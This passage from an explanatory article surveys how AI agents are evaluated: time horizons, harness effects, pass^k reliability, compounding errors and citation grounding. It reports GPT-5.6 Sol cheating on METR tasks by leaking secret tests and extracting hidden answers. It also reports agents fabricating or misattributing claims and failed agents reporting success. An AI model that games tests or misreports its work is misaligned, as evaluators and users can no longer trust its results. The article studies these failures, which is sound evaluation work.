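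METR measures agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates the horizon from an agent's results on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. An agent with a horizon of 11 hours succeeds on about half the tasks that would take a person 11 hours, however quickly the agent works.

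For these tasks, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

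| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these three values a robust measurement of what the model can do. The highest is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. The middle one has an interval that extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It is this uncertain because leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

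Each way of counting cheating runs has its own bias. Treating cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Treating it as success credits the model with software it never wrote. Discarding the runs leaves only the tasks on which METR detected no cheating, and these may be easier or harder than the rest. The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, is the most useful for a company that wants to hand over a day's programming, because a program that passes by leaking the secret tests is worthless outside the benchmark. Somebody assessing how dangerous the model could be shouldn't treat 11.3 hours as an upper limit.

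METR believes that the rate of cheating depends on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as on the model. To judge the overall ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, so that conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

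### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference lies in what the model can remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and shortens long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

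Getting the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Astra's scores of 99.9% and 62.7% are both correct, but they belong to different agents because the harnesses differed. Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Sol would also have scored higher in a different harness. Two months earlier,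 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and shortening long conversations tripled its results. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

A common harness is the right choice for comparing models from different companies, although it may disadvantage a model trained to rely on features the harness lacks. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's own software will learn more from the Provider Adapter score.

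A fault in the setup can lower scores without anybody noticing. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. In its environment, 22 of these solutions failed the benchmark's own tests and another 10 produced no verdict. The paper attributed these results to the setup and excluded the tasks. If it had tested only agents, it would have recorded failures on tasks that even the reference solution could not pass. It also ran an agent that does nothing and confirmed that it failed every remaining task. Both checks take little effort, and the second would expose tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

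### What traces reveal, and what it costs to read them

Somebody has to read the trace to discover that an agent copied its answer from the internet, because running a reference solution won't reveal it. Kirgis and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, collect several examples from it of what traces can reveal. One agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific article by running the article's code, but took the result from text files instead. Some customer-service agents charged or refunded more than twice the correct amount. An endpoint score would record that as a failure no worse than a harmless typing error.

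Other traces showed that a low score wasn't the agent's fault. In one evaluation, the benchmark told agents to withhold an answer in some cases, while the harness encouraged them to return as much as possible. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites the leaderboard's finding that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs. The scores alone don't explain why. Conflicting instructions are one possible cause, which a reader could check for in the traces.

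Traces can also reveal differences between agents with similar final scores. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 τ-bench airline tasks that they considered sound and in which the customer presses the agent to break the policy. They counted how often the agent gave in with an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much older GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Real customers often push for exceptions, so a business would want to know this before choosing between the two.

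Developers can correct a wrong answer key once and for all, but building better benchmarks is a less convincing solution to exploits. As Kirgis and colleagues argue, no designer can foresee every shortcut that an agent will find, and more capable agents are likely to find more of them. Even wrong keys are usually discovered only when somebody reads a failed run. Scoring errors on two other benchmarks had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 look 16 and 17% less accurate than they were.

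A trace can run to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and an LLM judge may have to read it several times while the evaluators refine its instructions. Kirgis and colleagues think this is better value than paying for more runs. The main burden is people's time, because a person then has to check the judge's results. The team asked two LLM judges to find the faulty airline tasks and compared their answers with its own list of 25.

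| Judge | Tasks flagged | On the team's list | Not on the list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |

The judges missed very few faulty tasks, so they are useful as a first filter. But between a quarter and a third of the tasks they flagged were sound by the team's standard, so deleting every flagged task would have removed nine or twelve good ones. Checking the flagged tasks by hand would mean reviewing 33 or 35 out of 50, which saves only about a third of the work. The saving would be larger on a benchmark with fewer faulty tasks.

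## Will an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

One run is weak evidence about the next, even when a benchmark scores every run correctly, because the same agent can pass a task and then fail it. An average success rate doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that scores 80% might fail one time in five on every task, or it might always fail the same fifth of the tasks.

### Counting repeated runs

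Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p and its runs are independent. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the chance that all k succeed, are then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark calculates these for each task and then averages them over the tasks. The table shows the results for two invented agents with the same average pass rate. It also shows their outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The squared term is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for a task it passes half the time.

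| | Solves every task 80% of the time | Always solves the same 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The erratic agent solves nearly every task within four attempts, so it is the better choice if something can pick out the successful run, as a test suite sometimes can for code. With refunds, the first attempt already moves the money, so a shop would do better with the predictable agent, provided the shop can recognise the tasks that agent always fails and give them to a person.

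Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a few runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits the standard estimators to Chen and colleagues for pass@k and to Yao and colleagues, who built τ-bench, for pass^k. The pass^k estimator is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent passes four of five runs, only one of the five possible groups of four contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 0.2. The estimate from a single task is very rough, but the errors tend to cancel out over many tasks.

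Real agents fall between the two extremes. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 130 of its 219 runs and Qwen3.7-Max in 129, but Qwen completed 37 of the emergencies on all three runs and Gemini only 31. That difference is small enough that it might disappear with more runs. Both agents were much more predictable than the erratic agent in the table. An agent with a 59% chance of success on every run of every task would complete only about 15 of the 73 on all three runs.

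*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, reports that failures on its "divert" tasks recur when agents attempt the same tasks again. On these tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best agent reached 0.111.

The newest models still vary between runs. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild a circuit by experimenting on its pins, and ran each model twice on 18 tasks. In the black-box setting, the two scores for the same task differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. The differences fell to 11.0 and 7.1 points in a second setting that used the circuit's function to guide the agents.

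### How errors build up over a run

Even a low error rate per step compounds over a run. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single error ruins the run, its chance of completing eight steps is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a task an agent can complete. If p is now the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is

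H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This gives an agent a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look tiny on a benchmark of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents do correct some mistakes. A refund agent that opens the wrong order may notice that the item doesn't match and open the right one, in which case 66% is too low. The figure is too high if one mistake makes the next more likely.

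Sinha and colleagues tested the second possibility with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each addition against the model's own previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

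Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so its accuracy must have dropped as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it.

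Models that reason before they answer largely escaped the effect. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 additions in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning agents are unaffected by their own mistakes in general, because it tested models from 2025 and adding numbers is a much narrower task than handling a refund.

Later work suggests that the kind of step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter and add 1 to it at each step. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed, probably because adding 1 is easier than looking up and adding a two-digit number. Inserting extra blocks of text into the conversation harmed the counter much more than it harmed the other work at each step. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that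 models don't recover after a wrong turn in a conversation.

Errors are not independent across agents either. In the refund example, suppose the first agent drafts a wrong refund 10% of the time and the reviewing agent misses 10% of wrong drafts in general. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of a wrong payment. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against this calculation, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A reviewer that tends to make the same errors as the first agent will miss more than 10% of that agent's wrong drafts.

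### Measuring reliability in 15 models

Pass^k measures only whether the agent succeeds again under the same conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure, with four dimensions taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Main metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency; similarity of the actions, and of their order, between runs; variation in cost and time |
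| Robustness | Success under changed conditions divided by normal success, with a maximum of 1. The changes are tool faults, new data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration: how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. Discrimination: the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence rating than a failed one. Brier score: 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
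| Safety | Share of runs that break no constraint; severity of the violations in the rest |

The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average would hide rare disasters.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known faults. Each agent attempted each task five times, with randomness set as low as possible where the model allowed a choice. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail, renamed fields and changed date formats, or had GPT-4o reword the instructions in the style of a hurried user. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

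Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the paper. These scores are somewhat too high, because five runs can agree by luck. The erratic agent above, whose true consistency is 0.36, would score about 0.49 on average over five runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. An early version of the paper reported lower figures because its formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The researchers have since corrected the formula.

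**Sensitivity to wording.** Agents kept 76 to 96% of their normal success when the instructions were reworded. Most recent models lost little on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage in τ-bench, where few sequences of tool calls make sense, than on the open web. The rewording may also have changed the difficulty of some tasks. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while an easier paraphrase just asks about Paris. Other paraphrases may be harder than the originals.

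By contrast, most agents coped with tool faults almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they may have encountered few faults. The researchers set 20% of calls to fail. In their published pseudocode, however, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. If the experiment ran this way, an agent would have seen a fault in only about 2% of its calls.

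**Calibration and discrimination.** An agent that always states 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which runs to check. For that, the agent also needs discrimination, which means being more confident on runs that succeed than on runs that fail. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude, although every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 on Princeton's leaderboard, where 0.5 is chance.

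The paper is not entirely consistent about discrimination on τ-bench. The main text describes a general improvement in recent models, but the plots show that skipping the tasks where their confidence is lowest doesn't help most models and helps Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 only modestly. With only 26 tasks, the trend is too uncertain to rely on.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more consistent, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeded only 16.7% of the time and still scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. Before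 the final version, a missing software component made agents fail every GAIA task that came with a certain type of spreadsheet, and such a fault also makes an agent look more consistent.

### Does capability make agents reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability until agents are nearly perfect. They agree that an agent that never fails needs no separate measure, since it is consistent by definition and can always state full confidence. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until agents are nearly perfect, two with the same success rate can differ in the way the agents in the first table do. If an agent keeps failing on the same tasks, developers can study those failures and keep it away from those tasks, which they cannot do if the failures occur on different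 tasks from run to run.

In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think accuracy in unsupervised, high-stakes work would have to reach 99.9 to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. They don't trust a straight-line projection of their own results, which would reach full reliability in three years, because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99%.

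Their reply is a good argument for measuring reliability, but it doesn't show that more capable models are no more reliable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on cases that required finding the root cause of a fault, and Sol was much more reliable. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. Most of Sol's advantage on these cases came from repeating its successes more consistently.

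Princeton's leaderboard shows the same pattern among its most accurate agents. The top four, which succeed 75 to 80% of the time, have outcome consistency of 0.81 to 0.87, while the next ten range from 0.55 to 0.73. The overall reliability score rises less, partly because one third of it is robustness, which had little room to grow because it was already above 0.8 for every agent. So "reliability lags behind accuracy" is true of this average, but someone who mainly wants an agent to succeed every time has gained more from better models than the average suggests.

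The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that returns the same ideas every time is useless, and an agent that tries different routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can weight each metric to suit their purpose, or leave it out. This is reasonable for the separate metrics, but the default overall score still gives one ninth of its weight to how closely an agent repeats its actions, so it penalises even harmless variation, such as reading the refund policy before opening the customer's order on one run and afterwards on the next.

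The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. Its two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, and another harness might give the same model a quite different profile. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on its harness. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, so the safety scores include its errors. The low-randomness setting may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings that maximise accuracy.

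### Do agents fail because they leave the usual path?

These metrics don't explain why an agent fails a task it has already solved. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) proposes that the agent drifts away from the tools that successful runs normally use. The study draws on Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. The analysis covers 2,286 model-task pairs.

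| Result over three runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success every time | 286 | 12.5% |
| Failure every time | 1,485 | 65.0% |
| Mixed | 515 | 22.5% |

Weaker models tended to have mixed results on a larger share of the tasks they solved at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 57.4% of the tasks at least once and 30.6% on all three runs, so its results were mixed on just under half of the tasks it could solve. For o4-mini, the share was 86%. Like the comparison of Luna and Sol, this is evidence that stronger models also tend to be more reliable.

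Lee defines the usual path, which he calls canonical, as the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs on a task. He then scores how closely a run follows it:

adherence = number of tools in both the run and the usual set / number of tools in either

If the usual set has three tools and a run uses those three plus one other, its adherence is 3/4. To avoid circular reasoning, Lee excludes all models from the same family when he works out a run's usual set. That leaves 488 of the mixed pairs with enough data.

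In these pairs, a model's successful runs averaged 0.060 higher in adherence than its failed runs on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee calculates that a difference of this size goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The gap was still 0.053 after he adjusted for run length. But the relationship is loose, since successful runs had the higher adherence in only 59.8% of the pairs.

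Lee also found that after an agent called a tool outside the usual set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. He concludes that small random deviations lead to further deviations until the run fails, and that this process is a cause of failure, not just a sign of it.

Comparing runs of the same model on the same task supports the view that leaving the usual path causes failure. The model's ability and the task's difficulty are the same in every run, so chance events during the run must explain why one passed and another failed. But the comparison does not show which chance event mattered, and leaving the usual path could be a symptom of a mistake the agent had already made.

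Suppose the refund agent opens the lamp order instead of the kettle order. Lee compares only the names of tools, so the run still looks normal: the agent used the usual tool, but with the wrong order number. The warehouse record then shows no parcel, so the agent starts searching old emails and delivery records. The mistake caused these unusual calls, and steering the agent back to the usual tools would leave it working on the wrong order. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor could affect both adherence and success.

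He argues that an early mistake does not explain the failures, because successful and failed runs show no significant difference in adherence during the first half. Comparing adherence would not reveal a wrong order number, for the reason just given. The result is also weak because the gap was almost the same at each point measured. It was 0.011 a quarter of the way through, 0.012 at the halfway point and 0.015 at three quarters, and only the last passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

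Most of the gap appears in the last quarter of the run, where it grows from 0.015 to 0.039. Part of this growth may reflect whether the agent finished the job. In one task, creating a milestone on GitHub, the usual set consisted of tools for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task complete. A run that breaks down before it writes the file will have lower adherence because it failed.

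Lee's example from this task looks more like a single wrong turn than a gradual drift. The failed run matched the successful one for five steps. At the sixth, it fetched a web page instead of writing the file, then made 32 more unusual calls without returning to the successful run's path. Unusual calls may also cluster simply because a detour often takes several calls. The clustering was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

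The practical proposal is a monitor that checks adherence three quarters of the way through a run and restarts the third of runs with the lowest scores. Lee estimates that this would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7%, but he did not restart any runs. The estimate comes from a statistical model and assumes that the new runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful ones do. It also covers only pairs with mixed results, in which an average run succeeds about 49% of the time. Trying again could therefore account for roughly half of the gain, even if the path had no effect. A real monitor would also have to work without information about which tasks the agent can solve or when a run is three quarters complete.

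Lee describes an experiment that would test the claim directly. It would copy a run at the point where drift becomes visible, let one copy continue and move the other back to the usual path, then compare how often each succeeds.

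## Are an agent's decisions and claims supported by what it observed?

In Run B, the invented refund from earlier, the agent's claim that the parcel had arrived was true, but the agent had observed nothing to support it. Studies of "hallucination" in agents often don't separate whether a claim is true from whether the agent had evidence for it, which makes their numbers hard to interpret.

### Four questions about one claim

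Suppose a refund agent justifies a payment by claiming that the parcel has arrived. An evaluator can ask four questions about this claim:

- **Truth:** has the parcel arrived?
- **Support:** does the record that the agent cites show that it has arrived?
- **Timing:** had the agent read that record before it decided to pay?
- **Influence:** did the record affect the decision?

The answer to each of the first three can be yes while the answer to the next is no.

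| What holds | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Support | The parcel has arrived, but the agent cites the order page, which shows only that the customer asked to return the kettle |
| Support | Timing | The agent pays first, then opens the warehouse record and cites it in the confirmation |
| Timing | Influence | The agent reads that the parcel has arrived and then pays, but it would have paid whatever the record showed |

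Support doesn't guarantee truth either, because the record itself can be wrong.

Someone has to look in the warehouse to find out whether the claim is true. An evaluator can check whether the claim is supported by comparing it with the cited record, but also needs the order of the steps to check timing. Cao and colleagues' data-faithfulness check covers both support and timing.

It is harder to establish that a record influenced the agent's decision, because a single trace shows what the agent read but not what it would have done if the record had been different. The evaluator has to change the record to "not received", run the agent again and see whether it still pays. Luo and Peng used this method in their experiment with planted answers.

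### Do the cited pages support the report?

Research agents search the web and write reports with links, which makes support fairly easy to test. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program split each report into sentences and paired them with their links. It applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link. It then fetched each linked page and checked whether the link worked. An LLM judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

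| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A link that works and leads to a page on the right topic is a poor guide to whether that page supports the sentence citing it. Links in these reports nearly always work, and the pages are usually on topic. GPT-5.4 had the best links of the six models but ranked second-worst on whether the cited pages supported its sentences.

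A sentence can fail the check and still be true. The judge gave a zero if the page contradicted the sentence or didn't mention the fact, or if the judge was uncertain. The rule for links at the end of a passage may also have attached some sentences to pages the agent never meant to cite for them.

Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 benchmark drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks differ in tasks, models and scoring rules, so it is safer to compare agents within one benchmark than across them.

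Onweller and colleagues found that more searching made support worse. When they raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained just as relevant. The researchers suggest that a model with many pages to combine is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the experiment covers only two models, and a longer search may also lead the agent to make more specific claims, which are harder to support than general ones.

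### Checking a whole research run

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's entire trace, because fetching the cited pages afterwards doesn't show what the agent had read when it wrote the report. Its benchmark, DeepHalluBench, treats research as a loop in which the agent plans, searches and summarises what it found.

A language model first breaks the trace into small pieces. It splits plans into single actions, summaries and the final report into single claims, and the user's request into single conditions. A request for a full-time job in Leeds, for example, contains one condition about hours and another about location. The evaluation software then checks each claim as follows:

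1. It divides the retrieved documents into passages of 15 sentences and picks up to five that best match the claim. For a claim in the final report, it looks only at the documents that the agent cited. For a claim made during the research, it looks at everything in the retrieval history.
2. A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another compares the claim with these passages. If this model is more than 99% confident that a passage supports the claim, the claim passes. Otherwise an LLM decides.
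3. If a claim with a citation fails, the software searches all the other documents that the agent retrieved. Support in one of those makes the error a misattribution. If none of them supports the claim, it is a fabrication.
4. If a claim from an intermediate step fails, an LLM compares it with earlier claims that passed. A reasonable inference from those also passes, and anything else is a fabrication.

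In the refund example, an agent that read the warehouse record but cited the returns policy as evidence that the parcel had arrived would have misattributed the claim. An agent that made the same claim without opening the record would have fabricated it, even if the parcel had arrived, because it had observed nothing to support the claim.

Unsupported claims are only one of the four kinds of error that the benchmark counts.

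| Category | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The agent fabricates or misattributes a claim | Share of all claims |
| Noise-induced | The agent finds relevant passages but doesn't use them | Penalty from 0 to 1 |
| Intent | An action departs from the request, or no action addresses one of its conditions | Share of actions plus share of conditions |
| Propagation | An action builds on a claim that the agent hallucinated earlier | Share of all actions |

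To calculate the noise penalty, the software groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. Each group that the agent ignored then adds

penalty = size of the group × number of lower-ranked groups used / rank of the group

If the agent ignores the most relevant group, which has three passages, and uses four less relevant groups, the penalty is 3 × 4 / 1 = 12. Ignoring a group of the same size ranked sixth while using one group below it adds only 3 × 1 / 6 = 0.5. The software sums the penalties and divides the total by an estimate of the worst possible result.

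Zhan and colleagues tested six research agents on 100 requests. For Grok, they could measure only grounding and noise, because its web page doesn't show the planning steps.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise penalty | Conditions neglected | Actions built on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
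| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The two kinds of grounding error, fabrication and misattribution, total 22 to 23% for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, but OpenAI's agent fabricates more and Perplexity's misattributes more. The difference matters because a misattributed claim only needs a new link, while a fabricated one needs new research or should be removed from the report.

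These rates are higher than a typical user would see. Zhan and colleagues selected 75 of the 100 requests because two other research agents had hallucinated most on them. They made the other 25 by changing a condition in an answerable question so that it had no answer.

Half of the requests, including these 25, call for a short answer. Salesforce's agent had the highest accuracy on this half, 40%, because it correctly reported that 80% of the impossible questions had no answer. It solved none of the answerable ones, so high overall accuracy doesn't show that an agent can find answers. Gemini's agent solved 12% of the answerable questions and answered every impossible question as if it had a solution. OpenAI's scored 28% on both kinds.

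Zhan and colleagues emphasise that early hallucinations lead to later ones. In the OpenAI and Gemini agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. But at most 1.8% of any agent's actions built on an earlier hallucination, so most of the links in these chains must be between claims. The software links two false claims when the earlier one implies the later one, which could mean that the first error caused the second or that the agent repeated itself.

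The noise results fit a simpler pattern in which agents rely on what they read first and on what many sources repeat. Among the most relevant groups of passages, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. Agents can easily miss a fact that appears on only one page, even if it settles the question. But a high noise penalty doesn't prove that the report is wrong, since an agent can reach a sound conclusion without using every relevant passage.

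The claim checker was right 95.2% and 87.3% of the time on two standard sets of fact-checking questions. Two annotators reviewed about 8,800 actions, claims and other pieces from 20 runs. They found problems in 71% of the pieces in the first round and about 4% in the third, after Zhan and colleagues had revised their instructions to the LLM. The 4% figure may be too low, because the team used the annotators' corrections to make those revisions. The team also told the LLM to assume support in doubtful cases, which would make the reported grounding errors too low.

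### Which step introduced the hallucination?

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the step that made an agent's answer wrong, which a list of unsupported claims doesn't do. It collected 693 runs from seven kinds of agent, mostly built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In 443 runs, the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer. For each of these, people labelled the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. In one run, the agent mixed up the definitions of three regions in its first step and passed them to a Python program, which then calculated the wrong result.

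"Hallucination" is used more broadly here than in DeepHalluBench. It includes arithmetic mistakes and failures to call a tool, which aren't claims about evidence. The researchers then asked 13 language models to read each run and name the responsible step. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which performed best.

| Category | Examples | Correct step named |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Inventing a fact, setting the wrong subgoal | 25.4% |
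| Retrieval | Searching for the wrong thing, misrepresenting a source | 45.1% |
| Reasoning | Drawing a wrong inference, miscalculating | 64.4% |
| Human interaction | Passing on incorrect information from the user | 50.7% |
| Tool use | Omitting a required call, using a wrong argument | 14.6% |
| All | | 41.1% |

Guessing at random would find 8.7% of the steps. People also found the task difficult, and their first labels agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time. Tool errors may be the hardest to locate because there is often no false sentence to notice. For example, a reader has to know that the task required a warehouse lookup to notice that it is missing.

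Reading one step at a time raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens. Long runs were harder. With the ordinary method, GPT-5 found 40.3% of the responsible steps in runs of up to five steps but only 23.9% in runs of eleven or more.

The benchmark is harder than a random sample of failures. Four models labelled every run before people did, and Liu, Yang and colleagues discarded the runs on which all four agreed, which removed the easiest cases. This filtering also makes comparisons between models less fair, because those four, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the 13 models tested.

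Searching only failed runs for the steps that caused the failure also misses unsupported claims that did no damage, which are common. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that debate a question before answering. They found errors in using tools or evidence in 39% of the successful debates and 38% of the failed ones. Successful and failed debates differed more in whether the group corrected its mistakes.

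However, giving the agents a way to retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Together, the results suggest that agents need access to evidence to answer well, but that counting their mistakes in using it is a poor way to predict which runs will fail.

### When a failed agent reports success

The agent's claim that it has done what the user asked matters in almost every run. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often this claim is wrong, using 9,876 τ²-bench runs from eight model families. 1,730 of the runs failed. A program searched the last message of each failed run for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", or admit failure, such as "I cannot".

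| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
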